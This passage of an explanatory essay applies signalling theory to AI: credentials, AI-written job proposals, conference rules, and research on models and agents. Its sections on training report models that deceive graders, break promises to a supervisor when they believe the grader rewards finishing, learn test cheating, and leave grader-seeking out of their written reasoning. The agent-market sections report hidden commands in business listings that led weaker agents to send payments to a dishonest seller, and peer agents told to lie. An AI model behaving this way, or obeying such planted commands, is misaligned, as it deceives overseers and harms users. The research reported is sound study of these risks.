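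If the two costs become equal, however, no requirement separates the groups. When education costs everyone *y*/20, everyone meets a requirement below 20 and no one meets one above it. If the costs are merely close, such as *y*/18 and *y*/20, only requirements between 18 and 20 separate the groups, and an employer who is unsure of the costs could easily miss that range. A language model that helps weak writers more than strong ones narrows the gap between costs in this way. Writing also has a ceiling, since a cover letter can't be ten times as relevant to a job as one that already answers every point in the advertisement.

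Able workers can be better off when a credential stops distinguishing them from less able ones. If half of all applicants are able and everyone meets the old requirement at the new, lower costs, they all earn the average wage of 1.5. After those costs, the less able keep 1.35 and the able 1.425, compared with 1 and 1.25 when the credential worked. If only a fifth are able, the wage is 1.2 and the able keep 1.125, so they are worse off than before. Total output is the same whether or not the credential works, because Spence's workers produce the same amount wherever they work. The credential's failure matters more to an employer filling a single, difficult job.

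### Differences in the skill of looking good

In the schooling example, the people who find the credential easy to earn are the ones the employer wants. But people may also find a sign easy to produce because they can afford coaching, have a knack for tests or have few scruples. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. Observers see only the resulting action. As the reward for a high action grows, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

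A test score can become a weaker sign of ability when more depends on it. Suppose that pupils' scores without special preparation have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 10 points. Preparation helps some pupils more than others, and when little depends on the result, the gain from it has a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances, 100 and 25, add up, so differences in what pupils would score without preparation account for 80 percent of the variation in scores. A pupil who scores 10 points above average would have been about 8 above without preparation. If a university place depends on the test, pupils prepare much harder, and the standard deviation of the gain might rise to 20 points. Differences in unprepared scores then account for only 20 percent of the variation, and a score 10 points above average suggests that the pupil would have been only 2 above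 without preparation.

If preparation helped all pupils equally, an examiner could subtract the gain from their scores, as the employers in Holmstrom's model subtract the effort they expect. Examiners can't do this when they don't know who is good at preparing.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. While little depends on the test, a teacher might use it to see which pupils need help. Once universities also look at the scores, she learns much less from them, although she uses the test as before.

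Making a sign equally easy for everyone to produce has opposite effects in the two examples. In Spence's model, it destroys the information the sign carries. In the school test, a free tutor who coached every pupil equally well would make the scores more informative, because they would no longer reflect differences in the cost of preparing. So when a new tool gives everyone the same help, the damage depends on whether the sign used to show what people would have done anyway or only what they could afford.

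### Effort that improves and effort that games

Preparing for a test can also teach people the subject. Whether they improve or merely raise their scores depends partly on how the evaluator combines the scores. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an evaluator who sees only scores can get people to put their effort into the activity she wants. No scoring rule can do this if people would score better by moving effort from that activity to another.

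Suppose a student has a fixed number of hours to spend on a course, and his grade is a weighted average of an exam mark and a homework mark. An hour of study raises both marks by 4 points. An hour of practising exam tricks raises only the exam mark, by 6 points, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 6. If only the exam counts, practising tricks raises his grade more than studying does. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points to the grade, while an hour of tricks or copying adds 3. Study is the best use of his time when the exam's share of the grade is between one third and two thirds.

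Now suppose a language model lets the student gain 20 homework points an hour by copying. To keep copying from raising the grade faster than study does, the teacher must limit homework to a fifth of the grade. To do the same for exam tricks, she must limit the exam to two thirds. She can't do both, because the two limits add up to less than the whole grade. The student can match the marks from an hour of study with 40 minutes of tricks and 12 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 8 minutes to raise both marks further. No other formula that rewards higher marks will help either. Easier copying has therefore ruined the whole grading scheme, including the exam, even though exam tricks work no better than before.

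The teacher has to change the evidence instead of the weights. If less predictable exam questions cut the return to tricks to 4.5 points an hour, study would again be the best choice when the exam weight is between 80 and 88 percent. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who may not fully understand how the evaluator judges them. In its model, people put in enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing, whereas in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model they always try to raise their scores.

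### Applications written by AI

Job applications are a good place to look for such effects because they used to take time to write, and employers used them to choose between strangers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

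Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average proposal and one in the top sixth. Employers had good reason to prefer better-tailored proposals, because tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

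After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring in a proposal, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the AI tool that the platform introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

To estimate how much information employers had lost, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before the change, assuming, as in Spence's theory, that abler workers find it easier to write good proposals. They estimated a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability, so tailoring accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in ability. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputations on the platform, accounted for only about 3 percent. Employers would pay an estimated $52 for one standard deviation more ability. One standard deviation more tailoring therefore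 indicated extra ability worth about $29, close to the $26 from the simpler analysis of who got the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 percent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4 percent, even though they no longer had to spend time on proposals. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1 percent, because the less able workers they hired were also cheaper.

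Part of the change came from competition on price. More capable workers tended to have somewhat higher costs of doing a job, perhaps because they had better alternative uses for their time. A good proposal had let them charge more and still win. When that advantage disappeared, the lowest bid won more often, and it was less likely to be theirs.

The hiring figures come from a simulation based on data from before language models, so nobody has observed these changes in who gets hired. The simulation assumes that proposals become completely uninformative and that employers find no substitute, such as a short paid trial. It also deliberately leaves out the effect of language models on the coding itself. If a weaker programmer with AI now does the job almost as well as a stronger one, as in the earlier example of the two programmers, employers lose less by hiring the weaker one. The evidence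 that proposals lost their value as signs is firmer, because Galdin and Silbert observed this in the market, although other things about the platform may have changed in the same years.

### Papers their authors may not understand

A proof of a difficult theorem used to be strong evidence that its authors understood the subject. That changed quickly in theoretical computer science in 2026. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it.

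Unlike a tailored job application, such a paper can be valuable in itself. The theorem is true whoever proved it, and a computer can sometimes check the proof. But the paper has become a poor guide to what its authors know. That matters to a conference where people expect speakers to answer questions, and even more to a department that wants to hire one of the authors.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. For the 2027 conference, the committee thought it was reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, and possibly many more if it didn't change the rules. It changed them, and STOC's public list still reached 1,665 papers. ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

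Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and anyone can read the submissions and see who wrote them. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantive use. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible, and AI may help with the slides but not give the talk.

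The five-paper limit restricts the number of submissions but doesn't show which authors understand their papers. The video can, because it still takes more work for those who don't. Suppose that preparing the talk takes a day for someone who understands the paper and eight days for someone who doesn't. If the chance of acceptance is worth three days' work, only the authors who understand their papers will submit. If someone does spend the eight days, the committee loses little, because most of that time goes into learning the material, which the committee wants authors to do.

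In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the video to work in roughly this way. He thinks an AI-generated video of an author would be too expensive for now, and that viewers could probably tell if AI had written the script. Neither obstacle looks permanent. He also worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, fluency is a gaming ability, and the talk reveals more about it as more depends on the talk.

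STOC's documents don't quite settle how much depends on the video talk. The committee says that it is evaluating the paper, and reviewers don't have to watch the video. Yet the instructions allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This spares reviewers from checking a long proof that nobody can explain, but someone who understands the proof and explains it badly could also have their paper rejected.

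A job interview can show how an author handles an unexpected question, which a recording can't. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Under the proposal, departments would consider any number of a candidate's earlier works but at most three from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate. Departments would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand these works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

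The July 2026 cut-off implies that a long list of older papers is still informative. The limit on newer papers removes the reward for producing many of them, but it doesn't show whether a candidate who submits three good papers understands them or merely obtained them. Questioning candidates is therefore the more important half of the proposal. It also takes more work, since somebody has to read the papers first. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates to submit a single paper and wasn't sure that his colleagues always read even that.

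Some institutions already limit the number of papers they consider. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes a European practice in which applicants attach three papers and the committee judges those. The German and Dutch research funders do something similar. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on used this format, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did, so applicants can't yet count on it. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks mathematicians to announce now which activities they will reward. A doctoral student choosing between learning a subject and producing papers in it needs to know this years before applying for a job.

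Other evidence of competence is also becoming less reliable. Fortnow expects that once committees use authors' statements about AI to judge them, people will word those statements carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Many recommendation letters now seem to come from AI. He also asks whether departments will end up rewarding skilful prompting and access to more expensive models, which would be an example of muddled information. He suggests, among other things, letting an AI interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would be uneasy with this.

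The paper repository arXiv has chosen a narrower rule. Maruccia (2026) reported for TechSpot that it will ban authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of AI text that they didn't check, such as a chatbot's remark left in by mistake. This punishes carelessness, but it won't affect an author who carefully proofreads a paper without understanding it.

### Training on a judge's approval

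Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, the judge whose scores shape the model may be a person, another model or a simple program. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, so scores don't reliably reflect quality even when the judge identifies every correct answer. A further problem arises when the judge can't always identify correct answers.

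Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge approves 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The judge approves 60 percent of all answers, and three quarters of those are right. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approves 60 percent of them, overall approval rises to 75 percent. The developer sees a higher score, but the model is no more accurate than before. Only 60 percent of the approved answers are now right, so approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

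In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a language model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making it better at the task.

As with guessing, a model can change in this way without knowing that a judge exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models also learn to act on what they believe their grader wants. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. In signalling terms, the two kinds of model are pooled, so good scores can't be used to tell them apart.

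To separate them, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

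| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest when it believed that honesty would score well, and much less honest otherwise. It could have learned to follow whatever the documents described, but the coding tests count against this. In those tests, the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but their responses changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

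Højmark and colleagues had good reason to use documents instead of telling the model what the grader wanted, since a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test and do what it thinks the tester hopes to see. But as a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. The increase in siding with the grader also varied by task, and the results come from unfinished versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released.

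The tendency grew much stronger in another model, gpt-oss-120b, after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after it. Learning to exploit one kind of flawed test seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

### When the reasoning becomes a sign too

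Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model did something, but it gives them only part of the explanation. Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act to suit a grader. Two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but acted to suit it in 39 to 42 percent. So even without any pressure to hide it, the models sometimes acted to suit the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning.

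Rewarding or punishing what the model writes could make the text even less informative, much as the teacher learned less from her test once universities started using it. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions it in 30 of those 40. If a penalty for mentioning shortcuts cut the mentions to 10 and changed nothing else, a developer who counted mentions would think the problem had shrunk by two thirds, although the model still took 40 shortcuts.

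### Better arguments without better judgement

The judge in these examples misses something, but De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried training with a judge that did its own job fairly well. They wanted to improve a small Google model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties at once. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism. It then judged them itself in pairs, and the training rewarded the winners.

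The judge's choices were close to people's. On a separate set of arguments that people had already rated, it chose the one people preferred 78.5 percent of the time when it reached a stable verdict, and 93 percent when people's preference was strong. The researchers then tested the model on material it hadn't seen in training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a difficult dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
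| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, which both look like signs of sound judgement. But it flattered narrators about as often as before, accepted users' framing more often and did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with clear right answers. It also used "must" and "should" far more often, which the judge rewarded more than any other feature of style, and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because".

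Falk and Zimmermann's participants made their estimates more consistent because they wanted to look skilled, and consistency stopped indicating accuracy. In this experiment, the model's consistency was an unintended side effect of training for good arguments, and it was no better as evidence of accuracy. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples made it even more consistent, and its verdicts changed in only 2.1 percent of cases. It also sided with narrators less often, in 26.8 percent of cases, but accepted the user's framing in 29 percent.

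These results come from one small model, and in a larger one, better arguments might come with better judgement. In the same study, a model several times larger was a much steadier judge, although it agreed with people only slightly more often. Training made the small model's moral verdicts more consistent, but it also made the model a less steady judge of arguments. The share of pairs it couldn't settle, usually because it changed its preference when the two arguments swapped places, rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. When it did reach a stable verdict, it agreed with people as often as before.

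## How AI agents judge one another's competence and reliability

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as research or shopping, increasingly have to judge other agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is reviewing a contract and looks in a public directory for another agent to summarise some of the clauses. The first agent can read how the second describes itself and exchange messages with it. It may also see records of past work, or a score for how similar the two agents are. But it can't see how good the second agent's work usually is or what that agent's owner has told it to do, so competence and reliability are hidden traits here too.

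### Outvoted by other agents

Agents often consult other agents before they answer, and those agents may be wrong. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that reads five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then gives the final answer on a user's behalf. The researchers secretly told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, inventing sources if that helped.

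The table shows how often the final answer was right. The science questions each have ten possible answers. The other questions are about short stories involving people of different ethnic groups. Some stories state the answer, and for those that don't, the right response is that nobody can tell.

| Misleading peers (out of 5) | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, story states the answer | o4-mini, story states the answer | o4-mini, story leaves it open |
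|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 51% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 29% | 60% | 83% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 72% | 28% |

GPT-4o got 47 percent of the science questions right on its own, so five honest peers helped it. Its accuracy fell quickly once misleading peers were in the majority. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted misleading peers better than GPT-4o when the story stated the answer, but five of them still led it to answer incorrectly more than a quarter of the time.

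Following a majority can be sensible. Suppose each peer is right 47 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the others' and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If three peers choose one answer and two choose another, the majority's answer is about eight times as likely to be right as the minority's. This reasoning fails when peers coordinate their lies, and an agent that never considers that possibility is easy to fool.

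The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the agent to base its answer on the peers' responses. This explanation is weaker for stories that state the correct answer, since the agent could read it for itself.

### Stronger and longer arguments

Ko and colleagues also varied who wrote the misleading arguments, using two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, one twice the size of the other. Both versions did worse when the larger one wrote the arguments. With three misleading peers, the smaller version got 30 percent of difficult exam questions right when the peers were copies of itself and 23 percent when they were the larger version. The larger version got 37 percent right when the peers were the smaller version and 31 percent when they were copies of itself.

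The researchers call this "perceived expertise", although no peer was labelled with its level of expertise. The larger model wrote more convincing arguments. GPT-4o is generally more capable than either version, yet it reduced accuracy less than the larger Qwen model did, leaving the two versions right 25 and 35 percent of the time. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents are more persuaded by arguments from a related model with a similar style.

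A single misleading peer became more persuasive when it wrote more, mainly on questions whose answers were stated in a story about gender. On these questions, the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 81 to 72 percent as the misleading argument grew from about 50 words to 250. On exam questions, the same change lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Even on the story questions, adding a second peer with a short wrong argument did more harm than lengthening the first peer's argument, cutting accuracy to 65 percent.

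The researchers also told three misleading peers to appeal to their own expertise, to logic or to the reader's emotions. Appeals to expertise and logic made the larger model less accurate on exam questions, but none of the three styles lowered the smaller model's accuracy any further. Claims of expertise therefore work somewhat like the confidence heuristic in people, except that here they misled the more capable model.

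These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But the results for o4-mini suggest that more reasoning alone won't solve the problem.

### Taking the first offer

A shopping agent has to judge sellers as well as arguments. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research built a simulated market where customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as tacos and parking, at the lowest price.

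The customers' agents chose the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A business could therefore more than quadruple its sales by replying first instead of third, without improving what it sold.

Simon's house seller also took the first satisfactory offer, but he had to answer each offer before seeing the next. A shopping agent can usually wait a few seconds and compare several. Suppose three restaurants could each charge anything between $10 and $20 for the same meal, with every price equally likely. The first offer would cost $15 on average and the cheapest of the three $12.50, so an agent that didn't wait would overpay by $2.50 per meal on average.

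When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to the minimum) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues think that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. But most of the models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw, so this can't be the whole explanation.

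Better presentation helped businesses less than speed did, at least with the stronger models. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, spread fears about competitors, or hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden commands often got them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

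Agents respond to labels that a platform adds. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that an "Overall Pick" tag made shopping agents much more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to. Both reactions are reasonable if the platform awards the "Overall Pick" tag honestly.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, on 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five weak models chose the first hotel listed 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, and more capable models chose more consistently. But the test varied the order of a list, not the order in which offers arrived. In Microsoft's market, too, a business's place in the search results had little effect on the stronger models, yet they still favoured the first offer. Kireyev's results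 therefore don't show that newer models wait for other offers before choosing.

A model's consistency also revealed little about what it would buy. Given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while the small model Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. Even within one family, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more per night for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, while the smallest model would pay $500 more. Someone choosing a shopping agent for its general ability would learn how reliably it follows its preferences, but not whether those preferences match her own.

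### How rational models think others are

In games, a player also needs to judge how far ahead the other players think. In Nagel's game of guessing two thirds of the average, a low guess usually means the player expects others to reason through many steps. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play this game in 4,200 trials. The instructions described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as AI models like the player.

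Of the 28 models, 21 clearly distinguished between these opponents, guessing lower against AI than against humans. The overall pattern suggested that they considered models like themselves the most rational, other models next and humans the least.

Guessing higher against humans is a good strategy, as Nagel's results showed. But the guesses may not measure how highly a model rates other models' reasoning, because the game is famous and a model may expect others to recall the textbook answer of 0 without working it out. Comparing each guess with the opponents' actual choices would show whether the model's expectations are accurate.

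A high opinion of other models' rationality can make cooperation harder, as it did for students who faced chess players. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions contained no information about the other player, all but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time, which is the standard answer for a single round.

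### Cooperating with agents that seem similar

Kundu and colleagues then told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of cases, but never cooperated at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

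Whether similarity justifies cooperation depends on how a player interprets the score. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice is independent of hers, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. GPT-5.4 mini often reasoned this way, which philosophers call *causal decision theory* because it counts only what a choice causes.

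*Evidential decision theory* also counts what a choice reveals. Let *b* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and suppose that he otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *b* is above 50 percent. If he otherwise does the opposite of what she does, defecting earns

$$b+3(1-b)=3-2b,$$

and cooperating is better only if *b* is above 75 percent. The models' written reasoning included both assumptions, though the first was more common. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but the argument for cooperating is strongest between exact copies, since the same program with the same input will normally make the same choice.

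The argument works only if the score helps predict how the other player will choose in this game. Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from one of ten sources, including difficult exam questions, moral dilemmas, personality tests and random coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but at 100 percent similarity they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. Three models sometimes cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

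People can be just as credulous. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Jerry Burger and others in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

Models were also poor judges of similarity. On a very difficult exam, pairs of models often gave different answers, and when they learned how rarely they agreed, they almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, it tended to see a close match, and the models cooperated much more and earned 1.62. Showing them only the answers lowered their estimates, so plausible explanations seem to make models judge each other as more similar.

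In this case the mistake helped, much as doubts about a partner's rationality can support cooperation. But it also lets others exploit the agents that make it. An agent that always defects earns 3 instead of 1 whenever its partner cooperates because of a high score, so its owner has a reason to obtain or invent such a score.

### Learning from what a partner does

Past behaviour is harder to fake than a similarity score, but agents don't always use it well. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their partners after each interaction on warmth and competence, two traits that psychologists use to describe first impressions. Warmth covers cooperation and honesty, so it is close to reliability as described here, while competence covers skill and consistent work. The agents gave evidence for their ratings and consulted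 the ratings before their next decision.

In a test of this, Qwen3-8B, a small model, played 50 rounds with a scripted partner. The partner had one fixed probability of cooperating and another of succeeding at its actions, so its willingness and competence could vary independently. The table gives the accuracy of the agent's judgements in the prisoner's dilemma, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Trait judged | Ordinary reasoning | With ratings |
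|---|---|---|
| Competence, all partners | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Cooperation, all partners | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Competence, inconsistent partners | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Cooperation, inconsistent partners | 0.02 | 0.49 |

An inconsistent partner cooperated either 85 or 15 percent of the time. If both kinds were equally common, three cooperative moves in a row would make the more cooperative kind about 180 times as likely as the other. Counting moves would have been enough to tell them apart within a few rounds, but the ordinary agent mostly failed to do so, even though it saw the same history.

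Better judgement also improved the agents' decisions. In a second game, where both players gain most if they trust each other, earnings fell 65 percent short of the best possible without the ratings and 15 percent short with them. In more realistic group tasks, the ratings improved performance by 3 to 29 percent. But the scripted partners had no reason to hide what they were like. An agent that expected to be rated could behave well until a betrayal became worthwhile.

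Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, studied partners who hide their aims. In a simplified New York, 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others with hidden identities tried to send them past billboards. Over ten rounds of training, the share of travellers who arrived rose from 46 percent to a high of 57 percent. Even in the safest round, 71 percent passed a billboard.

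When advised to go straight to a billboard, the travellers refused more than 90 percent of the time, so the harm mostly came later or indirectly. Some of it may have been accidental, because the count includes billboard visits that nobody suggested. Three other models that read the records agreed fairly well about whether a traveller was heading for its destination, but hardly at all about whether somebody had manipulated the traveller. An agent would probably also struggle to tell from a partner's past whether it had been manipulated.

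### Records of honesty

An agent can use a shared record to learn about partners it has never met. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had agents compete over limited resources and announce whom they planned to attack. Some agents lied about their plans even when they hadn't been told that lying was allowed. Agents used up the shared environment more slowly when they could see both how much of it was left and how well their neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions.

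The effect of reputation was less clear in markets where only the seller knows what the customer needs, as with Ely and Välimäki's mechanic. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that selling agents planned to cheat customers unless their instructions gave them some concern for others. A good reputation made them more honest only in some cases.

The customers' agents made cheating easier by looking at prices and ignoring what the seller had to gain. Suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic $20 and a major one costs him $60. If he charges $40 and $80, he earns $20 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If he charges $30 and $80, he earns more from the major repair and may recommend it to everyone. A customer equally likely to need either repair will expect to pay $60 on average with the first price list. The second seems to average $55,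 but she will pay $80 if he always recommends the major repair.

### Agents' accounts of themselves

An agent could also ask a partner to explain its part in earlier work. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such accounts match behaviour. The researchers gave 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents different attitudes to risk and put them in pairs. Each agent chose how far to venture into a dangerous area where rewards were larger, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. After each outcome, both agents divided the credit or blame. The researchers compared the results with those of 764 people who did the same task.

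Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' preferences. They also claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 8 for people. People adjusted when their partner had just moved towards them, but the agents showed no detectable sign of this.

People who gave more weight to their partner's interests also tended to divide credit and blame in a less self-serving way, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of its responsibility was therefore almost no guide to how much it had compromised. Self-reports were a poor guide for people too, since the link accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation. The study covers only one fairly old model, and the agents' attitudes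 to risk came from written instructions.

### Copies, code and cheap identities

Much of this resembles the way people misjudge one another, but AI agents differ from people in several ways that affect what an observer can learn. For example, many agents may be copies of the same model. If five copies agree, their agreement may be worth little more than a single opinion because they may all be repeating one mistake, whereas five people usually have somewhat different experience. Different companies' models can also make similar errors, as Kundu and colleagues point out, so consulting a second company's model doesn't guarantee an independent view.

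A judge trained on the same data as the agent it judges may share its blind spots and find its arguments natural. Ko and colleagues found that related models were especially persuasive, which is consistent with this, but they tested only a few model families.

Agents can also inspect one another's code, which people can't do with each other's minds. A simple program could read its partner's code and cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Two such programs can cooperate even in a single round, because neither owner can gain by substituting a program that defects. This is much harder with agents built on language models. Kundu and colleagues note that a true copy needs the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. If any of these differ, a partner can't predict what the agent will do by reading the model's billions of numerical settings.

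Finally, an agent's identity may be very easy to replace. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market where buyers can't see a product's quality and one dishonest owner can run several sellers, each with its own reputation. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. Suppose an honest sale earns $1,000 and a fraudulent one $10,000. A seller that cheats one customer in ten will earn $19,000 from ten sales instead of $10,000, while keeping a rating of 90 percent. If buyers insist on a perfect rating, the owner can close that seller and open another. Buyers then have reason to distrust all new sellers, including honest ones.

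### Forecasts about agent markets

The findings so far come from tests and simulations, so their implications for large markets run by agents are predictions. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* applies George Akerlof's 1970 theory of the used-car market to directories in which agents advertise their skills. Suppose half of the agents that summarise contracts are good. A good summary is worth $10 to the buyer and costs $8 to produce, while a bad one is worth $4 and costs $2. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7. Good agents then leave, and once buyers realise this, they will pay at most $4. Good summaries disappear, although buyers who could recognise them would have paid enough to cover their cost.

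Bansal and colleagues predict another kind of decline, in which businesses compete to answer fastest instead of improving what they sell. This follows directly from agents' preference for first offers, but markets or developers could easily prevent it by making agents wait for several offers before choosing. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might cooperate against their users, or all fail at once.

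Akerlof's prediction that the market will shrink depends on buyers realising that they may get poor quality and refusing to overpay. The customers' agents in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* were less careful. They took part considerably more often than people had in a comparable experiment, even though the sellers often meant to cheat them. A market of such agents might keep running at the buyers' expense instead of shrinking.

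## Ways of rewarding the decision rather than the impression

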